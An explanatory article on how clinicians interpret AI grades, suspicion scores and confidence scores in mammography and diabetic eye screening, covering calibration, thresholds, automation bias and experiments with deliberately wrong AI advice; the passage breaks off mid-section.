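# How clinicians use AI severity grades and confidence scores in diagnostic screening

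## What the software shows and who reads it

Diagnostic screening is the routine examination of people who have no symptoms, to find disease while treatment can still do the most good. Much of it relies on images, such as mammograms (X-rays of the breast) for breast cancer, photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes, and chest X-rays for tuberculosis and other lung diseases. A trained person, called the reader, interprets each image and decides whether the person screened needs further tests. Readers include radiologists, ophthalmologists, radiographers, nurses and graders without a medical degree. Since the late 2010s, a growing number of programmes have added software to this work. The software uses a neural network, a program trained on large numbers of labelled images, to give each new image a grade, a score or sometimes a percentage. Readers then have to weigh this result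 against what they see in the image.

### One visit, from image to decision

In the Region of Southern Denmark, women aged 50 to 69 can attend breast screening every two years. Staff X-ray both breasts, usually taking two views of each. Two radiologists later read the images, each without knowing the other's verdict, and record "normal" or "abnormal" (double reading). If they disagree, a third and usually more experienced radiologist looks at the images and both verdicts and decides (arbitration). If the outcome is abnormal, the woman is recalled for further tests.

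*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) examined 249,402 of these screens. The two readers agreed on 97.2% of them, and fewer than 3% ended in recall. There were 2,033 cancers, or 0.8% of screens, including interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due. The first reader alone detected 63.5% of these cancers, compared with 74.0% for the whole procedure.

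Rules for reading screening mammograms vary between services and countries. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) covers five British services. Four let the second reader see the first reader's verdict, and two sent every case that either reader wanted to recall to arbitration, even when both readers agreed. Norwegian readers score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and according to *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2 from either reader is enough to send the case to a consensus meeting. In the United States, one reader usually decides alone.

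In a double-reading programme, software can assist the readers with marks and scores, replace one of them, or sort the examinations so that some get one reader and others get two. The Swedish MASAI trial, with more than 105,000 women, combined sorting with assistance. According to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026), one or two radiologists read each examination in the AI arm, and the software scored both the whole examination and suspicious regions within it. Formally, the reader still makes the decision. The American regulator, the FDA, cleared Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, only as a reading aid. Under the FDA's clearance document (2024), physicians should not base a patient's management solely on the software's analysis, but they may consult it before, during or after their own look at the images.

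Diabetic eye screening follows a shorter path and relies less on doctors. A nurse or technician photographs the back of each eye, often in a primary-care clinic. A trained grader then grades the photographs on a severity scale, and the programme refers anyone at or above an agreed grade to an ophthalmologist. Unclear images go to a senior grader or a doctor. Where software does the first grading during the visit, the nurse may be the only person who sees its output before the patient leaves.

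### Severity grade, suspicion score, confidence score

A severity grade states how advanced a disease is. The usual example is the international clinical scale for diabetic retinopathy, which has five steps.

| Step | What the eye shows |
|---|---|
| No apparent retinopathy | No abnormalities |
| Mild non-proliferative | Only microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the smallest vessels |
| Moderate non-proliferative | More than microaneurysms, less than the severe step |
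| Severe non-proliferative | More than 20 haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina, or beaded veins in at least two quarters, or prominent abnormal small vessels in at least one; no new vessels |
| Proliferative | New blood vessels, or bleeding into the gel of the eye or in front of the retina |

The severity grades are ordered but not evenly spaced. Each is defined by visible lesions, so a reader who doubts a "moderate" grade can check the photograph for them.

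BI-RADS, the standard set of categories for reporting breast images, reflects the likelihood of cancer and the next step in care, from routine screening through early follow-up to biopsy, rather than the stage of the disease. The categories are: 1, negative; 2, benign; 3, probably benign (at most a 2% chance of cancer); 4, suspicious; and 5, highly suggestive of cancer (at least 95%). A 0 means that the reader needs more images. A very small tumour can be a 5 if it has the classic appearance of cancer. The same number can also mean different things on different scales that run from 1 to 5. A woman with a BI-RADS 2 returns to routine screening, whereas images scored 2 on the Norwegian scale go to a meeting.

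A suspicion score ranks images, or regions within an image, by how likely disease is. Transpara gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100 and the whole examination a score from 1 to 10, which some installations show only as "low", "intermediate" or "elevated". *Breast cancer diagnosis*, a Healthcare in Europe report on an eye-tracking study, describes a display of this kind. Diamonds mark calcifications, circles mark soft-tissue lesions, and the number beside the mark is yellow for intermediate risk and red for very high risk, which began at 80 in that display. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a Korean product, gives an abnormality score from 0 to 100, often with a percent sign, and colours the suspicious area with a heatmap.

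A confidence score estimates how likely the software's output for an image is to be correct. *GazeRIB* (2026), a study of chest X-ray software with four severity classes, shows how one network can produce all three figures at once. The network assigns a probability to each class. The class with the highest probability is the grade, that probability is the confidence, and the sum over the three diseased classes is a score for "any disease". In an invented example, an image gets 40% for normal, 25% for mild, 20% for moderate and 15% for severe. The grade is "normal", the confidence is 40%, and the score for any disease is 60%. A reader who sees only the grade would think the image is clear, even though the network's output makes disease more likely than not.

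Even specialists describe suspicion scores as if they measured probability or certainty. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* calls Lunit's suspicion score a "malignancy probability score". Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, describe the 0-to-100 case score of iCAD's ProFound AI, also a suspicion score, as reflecting the algorithm's certainty that the mammogram contains a cancer. The Danish data show that Lunit's score is not a probability. Only 18.4% of the women who scored above about 81% had cancer. If the score were a probability, at least 81% of them would have had it.

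### From the last layer of the network to the number on the screen

The final layer of a classifying network produces one raw number for each possible answer. These numbers can be negative and have no natural unit. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. The value for answer k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all answers j, where z_k is the raw number for answer k. The results have the form of probabilities, but only a comparison with outcomes can show whether they match real frequencies.

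Makers of screening products then modify the output. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* describes how Lunit's software scores each suspicious region in each view. The highest of these scores becomes the breast's score, and the higher of the two breast scores becomes the examination's score. A threshold chosen by the user turns that score into a yes or no. The result therefore depends on the single highest-scoring region, and several faint suspicious regions do not add up to a higher score.

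Transpara adds a step, using a proprietary look-up table to convert the highest region score into an examination score from 1 to 10. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) learned this from the company, as they report in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*. According to an earlier clearance summary, republished by Innolitics, the table is meant to place about 10% of mammograms without cancer in each of the ten categories. The score is therefore a rank, and a 10 means that the examination looks more suspicious than roughly nine in ten cancer-free ones. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* found that 798 of 7,533 Australian women (10.6%) scored 10 at their first screen, and most of those 798 did not have cancer.

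The rank is still informative. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* reports that, in a Norwegian sample with extra cancers, 92.7% of screen-detected cancers and 40.0% of interval cancers scored 10. But the scores, which divide the maker's reference images into ten equal groups, do not necessarily divide other populations equally. In the same sample, 23.9% of examinations with a negative outcome scored 1, rather than the expected 10%.

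The bands that group the scores are also conventions, and they have changed. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* gives 1 to 7 as low, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as elevated. For version 1.7.3, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* states that any region score of 60 or more gives the examination a 10. For version 1.7.1, used on three-dimensional mammograms, *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases* reports vendor bands in which a single lesion is "elevated" from 75. A lesion scored 65 would be intermediate under the 1.7.1 bands but would put the whole examination in the top category under the 1.7.3 rule.

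The score can also vary between repeated images of the same lesion. Alström and colleagues X-rayed an artificial breast five times at the same ordinary clinical setting. It contained a lesion that radiologists would have recalled, and Transpara's score for that lesion ranged from 33 to 56, which crosses the boundary between risk categories. The spread may be smaller in real women, because an artificial breast is not a patient and the network never trained on one.

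### Thresholds and the measures of accuracy

Comparing a score with a reader's yes-or-no answer requires a threshold. Kühl and colleagues set theirs at 80.99, the score at which Lunit's software cleared the same share of healthy women as the average first reader. Their results illustrate each of the common measures.

Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, was 62.6% for the software at that threshold and 63.5% for first readers. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, was 97.7% for both, by design. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease, was 18.4% for the software and 18.7% for first readers. Negative predictive value, the share of cleared people who do not have it, was 99.7% for both. The software and first readers flagged similar numbers of women with cancer, but partly different women.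 The software flagged 117 of the 558 interval cancers, compared with 39 for first readers, but fewer of the cancers that the programme had detected, 1,156 compared with 1,252.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed cases. In ScreenPoint's own test for the FDA, Transpara 2.1.0 found 97.4% of cancers on ordinary mammograms at a specificity of 70%, 95.2% at 80% and 80.8% at 97%. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen image with disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Transpara's AUC was 0.960 in that test, where 13% of the examinations were cancer cases. Predictive values from that test set would mislead anyone running a screening programme, because they depend heavily on how common the disease is.

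A threshold that works on one make of mammography machine can fail on another. Blum and colleagues ran ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three makes. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips, and the best thresholds were 37, 30 and 16, respectively. With a common threshold of 23, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on the Philips machines, compared with 2 of 62 on the Siemens machines. A reader who has learned on one make of machine that a score of 15 is nothing to worry about would be wrong to assume the same on another.

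No fixed correction can fix this problem. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three other systems on Swedish images, and this time GE images needed the lower threshold. Applying a threshold from GE images to Philips images raised the false-positive rate by between 63% and 442%, depending on the system. Applying a threshold from Philips images to GE images lowered cancer detection by 13% to 33%.

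Thresholds can also become outdated. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammography system silently at two London services in 2023 and 2024, using thresholds they had set on images mostly from 2016. After two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for first readers. When the team adjusted the thresholds, the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Likely causes of the mismatch included newer X-ray machines and more specific human readers. The problem was the cut-off rather than the software's ranking, which had a per-breast AUC of 0.98 both before and after the adjustment.

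### Calibration

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, one in five of the images it scores at 20% shows disease. The usual measure of calibration for confidence scores is expected calibration error, for which zero is perfect. To calculate it, researchers sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of images.

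Imaging networks often start out badly calibrated, even when they are accurate. A simple correction called temperature scaling divides the final layer's raw numbers by one constant before the softmax. The constant is chosen using images held back from training. This makes the percentages more or less extreme without changing the order of the answers. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites earlier work by the same authors in which temperature scaling cut calibration error by 85% to 95% on cervical cell samples. The benefit may be smaller for other images. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the benefit of such corrections varied considerably across four biomedical datasets, with skin images among those that clearly improved.

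Published calibration figures can make a system look better than it is. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) tested the same kinds of network in two ways. One standard network's calibration error was 0.0034 when images from the same patient could fall into both the training set and the test set, but 0.0321, more than nine times as large, when patients were kept apart. Good calibration at the developer's hospital also may not carry over to another hospital, according to earlier cross-hospital studies reviewed in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026). For breast screening, Kelly and colleagues judged their system's calibration acceptably consistent across groups of women, but noted that it was not perfectly calibrated to give a probability of disease.

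The confidence that general-purpose models state in words or percentages is much less reliable. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) asked language models that accept images to answer medical questions and state how sure they were. These were test questions, not a screening task. On the hardest set, one model, MedGemma-4B, was right 23.8% of the time with a calibration error of 0.656, which fits an average stated confidence of around 90%. Further training reduced the calibration error to 0.184 but barely changed the accuracy.

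Their comparison also shows a weakness of calibration error as a measure of confidence scores. On an easier set of questions, a rival method reached a very low calibration error of 0.050 by giving nearly every answer a confidence close to the model's average accuracy. Its scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.693. Their own method had a larger calibration error, 0.184, but an AUC of 0.926. Its scores would be more useful to a reader deciding which images deserve a second look, even though they are less well calibrated.

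## How a reader should weigh a score, and what theory expects to go wrong

A score and a reader's own assessment of the image are two pieces of evidence about the same person. Probability theory has a rule for combining them, and most of the errors psychologists expect readers to make are departures from it.

### Combining a score with a reader's judgement

In an invented example, a breast screening programme examines 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, so a woman's chance of cancer before scoring is 0.6%. The software places 1,000 women in its top score band, including 51 of the 60 with cancer. A woman in that band therefore has about a 5% chance of cancer (51 in 1,000), while the chance for everyone else is 0.1% (9 in 9,000).

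The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a top score points to cancer. It is the share of women with cancer who get a top score, divided by the share of women without cancer who get one. Here the first share is 51 of 60, or 85%, and the second is 949 of 9,940, or 9.5%, so the ratio is about 8.9. To update a probability, the reader converts it to odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio and converts the result back to a probability. The odds of cancer before the score are 60 to 9,940, or 0.0060. Multiplying them by 8.9 gives odds of 0.054, which convert to a probability of about 5%, the same as before.

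The ratio is more useful than the 5% because it also works when the reader already knows something about the woman. Suppose a reader who hasn't seen the score notices a faint asymmetry on a mammogram and puts the chance of cancer at 2%. The odds are 2 to 98, or 0.020. If the score is then found to be in the top band, the odds rise to 0.18 and the probability to about 15%.

Two independent reasons for suspicion should leave the reader more suspicious than either would alone. Each piece of evidence separately raised the probability from a starting point of 0.6%, so the 2% to 5% that many people would guess is too low.

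The 15% is right only if the reader and the software err independently. Among 5,000 women whom the reader puts at 2%, 100 have cancer. With independent errors, 85 of those 100 get a top score, as do 9.5% of the 4,900 others, or about 468. Cancer is then present in 85 of the 553 women with a top score, or 15%. But the harmless tissue that made the reader suspicious may also raise the software's score. If 25% of the healthy women and 75 of the 100 with cancer get a top score, the likelihood ratio falls to 3 and the chance of cancer to 75 in 1,300, or about 6%. A programme that recalled women at 10% or above would recall the top-scoring women under the first assumption but not the second. Shared errors also make a low score less reassuring. It would lower the reader's 2% to 0.3% if the errors were independent, but only to 0.7% if they overlapped this much.

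Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treat a person and a computer aid reading X-ray films for cancer as one composite system. What makes such a system dependable is often redundancy and diversity, where diversity means that the person and the machine fail on different films. Lunit's threefold lead over first readers on the Danish interval cancers suggests some diversity, but part of that lead comes from the choice of cases, because the programme's own readers had missed all of these cancers.

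No product described so far displays a likelihood ratio, let alone one adjusted for what the reader has already noticed. A programme could estimate the adjusted ratio by recording readers' opinions before they see the score and then tracking the women's outcomes. Without such records, a reader can only guess whether a top score should raise a 2% probability to 6% or to 15%.

### What a confidence score can add

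As the comparison of language models showed, good calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful for finding errors. If software grades 100 images, gets 90 right and shows 90% confidence every time, the reader can't use the scores to tell which ten are wrong. If it instead shows 95% on 80 images, of which 76 are right, and 70% on the other 20, of which 14 are right, the scores are still perfectly calibrated. But six of the ten errors are now among those 20 images, which the reader can check more carefully.

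A high confidence figure is even less informative when the disease is rare. In the programme with 60 cancers among 10,000 women, software that called every mammogram normal would be right 99.4% of the time. It could show 99.4% confidence on each mammogram and be perfectly calibrated, yet miss every cancer. The reader needs to know whether confidence drops on the cancers the software misses.

A programme can also use fixed rules to act on confidence, so that the reader doesn't have to weigh it. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes a design with two thresholds. The software treats scores below the lower threshold as confidently normal and scores above the upper one as confidently suspicious. It refers cases with scores in between to the radiologist.

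Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found tentative evidence that a rule may use software's probabilities better than people do, although their participants solved visual puzzles and were not clinicians. Each person had ten puzzles, and the software's answer was right on six. The group that saw a probability for every possible answer solved 60.5%, the highest of four assisted groups, but the differences between those groups were not statistically significant. The researchers then applied a rule to that group's responses, accepting the software's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise keeping the participant's answer. This raised accuracy to 69.5%.

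The gain came from accepting good advice more often. The rule agreed with 95.0% of the software's correct answers, compared with 75.8% for the participants. It corrected slightly fewer of the wrong ones (31.2% compared with 37.5%). The probabilities therefore contained information that the participants had not used. Cohen and colleagues devised the rule afterwards and did not test it on a new group, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

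### Automation bias and its origin in aviation

The idea of automation bias comes from 1990s research on aircraft cockpits, where computers were taking over navigation and instrument monitoring. Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it, as when a reader overlooks an unmarked tumour. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive from the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when a reader recalls a healthy woman because of a false prompt. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, instead use "automation bias" only for the response to incorrect advice and link missing advice to complacency.

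In Skitka's experiment, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

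The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events on which the aid was silent, compared with 0.18 for students who had never had an aid. They also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Even so, the aided students gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68, because they gained about 11 on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about two on the silent events and about four on the wrong instructions.

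Summaries can easily omit that result. The abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which describes a comparison with the same design, reports that people without automation outperformed those with a highly but not perfectly reliable aid. The two results can both be true if they refer to different sets of events. An experiment that scores people only on events where the aid fails will show harm even if the aid helps overall.

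Attention is one likely mechanism. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. A reader with a long list of mammograms may likewise spend less time on regions without a prompt. Handing over responsibility may be another mechanism. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66). The students as a group made errors even though they underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

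Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no significant difference in either kind of error. This matters for double reading, where two readers may see the same software output. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect. Teaching students about the two errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. This makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a person something to check, whereas they have to watch everything to catch a problem the software doesn't flag.

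Experienced professionals can make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable as part of the experiment did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation and less likely to make errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues they would have expected but that had not been there. If readers do the same, asking them afterwards what they saw in an image will not reliably show how the software influenced them.

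The comparison with medicine is limited because the students had gauges that were never wrong, so following the aid over a gauge was clearly a mistake. A reader's own impression of an image can be wrong. If the software is often right when the two disagree, a sensible reader will sometimes defer to it and sometimes be wrong as a result. That error is bias only if the reader gave the software more weight than its record justified.

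### Anchoring, neglect and double counting

Anchoring means starting a judgement from a figure seen earlier and not adjusting far enough away from it. A reader who sees a high score before the mammogram may find the asymmetry more worrying than they otherwise would. As the example above shows, a reader should move towards an informative score. It is an error to move too far, or to move towards a figure that carries no information.

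Anchoring can also make a reader count the same evidence twice. Suppose seeing the top score raises the reader's estimate from 2% to 4%, though that estimate is meant to be independent of the score. If the reader then updates the 4% for the same score, the result is 27% instead of 15%. Recording an opinion before seeing the score would prevent this, but it takes time and gives the reader a first answer to defend.

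Readers can make the same mistake without anchoring when the display repeats one signal in several forms. A reader who treats Lunit's examination score and the region score it comes from as two separate warnings would multiply the odds by 9 twice, which in the example raises the probability from 2% to 62%. Agreement between two readers who have both seen the score is also weaker evidence than agreement between two who have not.

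Automation neglect is the opposite error, giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse of automation, which means relying on it too much, from disuse, an older term for much the same error as neglect. Screening gives readers a reason to discount warnings, because most are false. In the example, 949 of the 1,000 women with a top score are healthy, so a reader sees almost 19 false warnings for every true one. A top score still multiplies the odds of cancer by about nine, but readers learn from daily experience that the warning is usually wrong. They also learn about false warnings sooner than about missed cancers. A reader can find out within weeks that a recalled woman was healthy, but a cancer dismissed despite a high score may not come to light for a year or two.

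Readers may also trust their own judgement too much. In another of Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiments, 27 people solved 37.0% of the puzzles alone. They then saw answers from software they had been told was right about 76% of the time, but their accuracy rose only to 49.8%. The more confident they were at first, the less likely they were to adopt a conflicting answer. Later experiments measured both neglect and automation bias in clinicians, sometimes in the same readers. The two can coexist because a reader may dismiss a prompt on a harmless-looking patch and still take the absence of other prompts as a sign that the rest of the image is clear.

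Readers may also find it harder to stay vigilant when disease is rare. In the example, someone who reads 100 mammograms a day sees a cancer about every two days. In the lower score band, which has one cancer per 1,000 mammograms, they would see one every ten working days. Readers are right to expect fewer cancers in that band, and they should require stronger evidence for a recall. But if they rarely find anything, they may also search less thoroughly and miss visible tumours. Software that sorts mammograms by score can make this worse by creating long runs of nearly all-normal images.

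### When the gains outweigh the losses

The effect of software on a reader's sensitivity depends on how often the software misses a cancer as well as on how the reader responds. If m is the share of cancers that the software misses, then

sensitivity = (1 − m) × sensitivity on cancers the software marks + m × sensitivity on cancers it misses.

In an invented case, the software marks 850 of 1,000 cancers and misses 150, so m is 15%. Without the software, the reader finds 76% of the cancers it would mark but only 50% of those it would miss, because cancers that are hard for the software tend to be hard for people too. With the software, the reader finds 84% of the marked cancers but only 30% of the unmarked ones, because the lack of prompts is reassuring.

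| | Found without software | Found with software | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 850 cancers the software marks | 646 | 714 | +68 |
| 150 cancers the software misses | 75 | 45 | −30 |
| All 1,000 | 721 | 759 | +38 |

Automation bias is severe in this case, because the reader misses two in five of the unmarked cancers they would otherwise have found. Sensitivity still rises from 72.1% to 75.9%.

If m is the share of cancers the software misses, g is the reader's gain in sensitivity on marked cancers, and l is the loss on missed ones, the software helps as long as (1 − m) × g is greater than m × l. This means m must be below g / (g + l). With a gain of 8 percentage points and a loss of 20, the break-even point is 8/28, or about 29%. Software that missed a larger share of cancers would lower this reader's sensitivity.

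In an experiment with images chosen so that the software missed half of the cancers, the same reader's sensitivity would fall from 63% to 57%, even though the reader's behaviour had not changed. Such an experiment can measure the loss on cancers the software misses well, because it contains many of them. It cannot show the net effect in a programme unless someone replaces its value of m with the programme's. Even that assumes that readers behave the same way when errors are rare, and they may check less after a long run of correct advice.

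Shared errors limit both the harm and the benefit of the software's marks. If a reader would have missed all the unmarked cancers anyway, automation bias cannot make them miss more of those cancers. A reader who already finds the marked cancers gains little from the marks. The largest benefits and the largest losses are both possible when the reader and the software miss different cancers.

The effect on healthy women has to be calculated separately, and small changes matter because there are so many of them. In the first example, a reader who recalled an extra 5% of the 949 healthy women with top scores would add 47 false alarms. If low scores spared 1% of the 8,991 other healthy women a recall, there would be 90 fewer false alarms. An average cannot settle whether the gains justify the harm, because they fall on different women. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues argue in *Computer Aided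 Detection* that designers of such tools have to balance the possible gain for some patients against the harm to others.

### Simulating the influence of software in a whole programme

In a programme with double reading, one reader's error does not necessarily decide the outcome. Researchers in the Australian state of Victoria used 149,105 past screening episodes with known outcomes to simulate what would happen if software influenced the readers. Their software had a sensitivity of 75.0% and a specificity of 96.0%, compared with 66.3% and 95.6% for the average radiologist. Episodes with scores in the top tenth included 81.8% of all cancers, close to the 85% in the invented example.

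In the simulation, a reader whose decision differed from the software's yes-or-no answer switched to that answer with a set probability, which the researchers varied up to 50%. In one version, readers switched only when the software was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in the third, which represents automation bias, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers assumed this behaviour rather than measuring it. Real readers would probably switch more often when an image was doubtful or a score was extreme, but the simulation did not include these effects.

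| Pathway | Sensitivity and specificity without influence | Effect if readers switch regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers and an arbitrator, no software | 79.8%, 96.0% | None |
| One reader with software | 66.3%, 95.6% (average reader) | Performance moves up towards the software's own |
| Software replaces one of the first two readers | 82.3%, 96.3% | Sensitivity falls below the current programme's once the arbitrator switches in about 30% of disagreements |
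| Software decides the clearest cases, people read the rest | 81.7%, 96.6% | Performance moves down towards the software's own |
| The 90% with the lowest scores get one reader, the rest get two | 77.2%, 95.7% | Little change |

Automation bias helps the single reader because the software is better than the average radiologist. An average radiologist who switched to the software's answer in half of all disagreements would have a sensitivity of about 71%, halfway between their own and the software's, whatever their reasons for switching. The same habit would harm the performance of a radiologist who was better than the software.

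Deferring to the software can do much more harm at arbitration. Arbitrators in Victoria, who saw both earlier readers' decisions, caught 97.5% of the cancers that reached them, and the software was far less sensitive. If they deferred to it, they would dismiss cancers that one of the first two readers had already spotted. The stage at which a programme shows the score can therefore matter as much as how strongly readers respond to it.

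Sending some examinations to one reader and others to two, broadly the design of the Swedish MASAI trial, gave the widest range of results among the double-reading pathways. If the software had no influence on readers, this pathway did worse than the current programme. If readers switched in 15% of disagreements, and only when the software was right, it matched the current programme. If they switched in 50%, its sensitivity was 3.4 percentage points higher than the current programme's, with a specificity of 97.7%. If readers instead switched only when the software was wrong, sensitivity fell to about 73% and specificity to 93.5%. The results of this pathway therefore depend mainly on whether readers can tell when the software is right.

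## Experiments in which the software is wrong

The researchers in Victoria had to assume how often a reader would switch to the software's answer. Experiments can measure this by showing readers output that the researchers know to be wrong. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues ran an early test with computer-aided detection, older software that put marks on mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), 20 film readers saw 60 cases, half of them cancers, and the software's output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same films without the software. The readers with the software found fewer cancers on average, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had not marked correctly. The two groups were different people, so some of the gap may have come from differences between the readers. Most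 later experiments compare each reader's results under different conditions.

### Planted BI-RADS categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category. The screen showed a category that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI system's suggestion. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

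| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Average over the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, using 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the society that publishes the journal.

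The experiment compared readers' accuracy with right and wrong advice but had no unaided arm, so part of the gap may be a benefit from the right advice rather than harm from the wrong advice. The press release describes accuracy as falling when the advice was wrong, which suggests, incorrectly, that readers were also tested before they had advice.

If the two sets of mammograms were equally difficult, readers who ignored the suggestions would have done about equally well on both. The gap of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers, and 37 among very experienced ones, is therefore strong evidence that the suggestions influenced them. If right suggestions did not make the inexperienced readers worse, their unaided accuracy was at most about 80%, so the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by at most 60 points.

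The net effect depends on how accurate the readers would have been alone. An inexperienced reader who was 70% accurate unaided would have lost about 50 percentage points on the 12 wrong suggestions and gained about 10 on the 28 right ones, and so done worse overall. One who was 50% accurate unaided would have lost 30 points on the wrong suggestions and gained 30 on the right ones, and so done better overall, because more of the suggestions were right. The break-even point is an unaided accuracy of 62%, shown in the last column.

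Accuracy here meant choosing the exact BI-RADS category, so the figures do not show how many cancers the readers would have missed. Recording a 4 instead of a 5 counted as an error, although both normally lead to a biopsy. So did recording a 2 instead of a 4, which would send a woman with a suspicious finding back to routine screening. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high. Their average score on the study's measure of bias in those cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

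In a small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries) on 20 brain scans, both with and without software. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without the software. For moderately experienced readers, the count fell from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times both with and without the software. Wrong warnings can therefore make inexperienced readers much less accurate, while experts may be able to dismiss them.

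The effect also seems to depend on the task. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases without images. They chose the right BI-RADS category in 72.7% of 150 assessments when the AI's risk estimate fitted the case and in 62.0% of 150 when it did not, a difference that could be due to chance. There was a clearer drop in how often they chose the right next step, from 84.0% to 67.3%. A written case describes what the image shows, so residents have a firmer basis for disagreeing with the estimate than readers who are unsure what they are seeing.

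Bad advice may mislead doctors whether it comes from software or from a colleague. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Readers may even be more suspicious of software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* gave second readers a first opinion from either software or a radiologist. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that they would overturn it were about twice as high if it came from the software.

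Dratsch suggested several safeguards that the experiment did not test, such as showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions. In the flight simulations by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance.

### Wrong advice before and after the first read

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues used less obvious errors and included an unaided session. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026), six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, with at least a month between sessions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists first read without the software, then with its BI-RADS-like category, and finally with the category and a heatmap. Half of the mammograms showed cancer. The researchers shifted 30% of the software's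 categories by one step without telling the readers.

For some mammograms, readers saw the category before making a decision, and the researchers counted automation bias when a reader followed a shifted category. For others, readers saw it after giving a first answer, and the researchers counted an error when a reader gave up a correct first answer for the shifted category. They called this error "anchoring-related revision bias", although the reader had moved away from the first answer instead of staying close to it.

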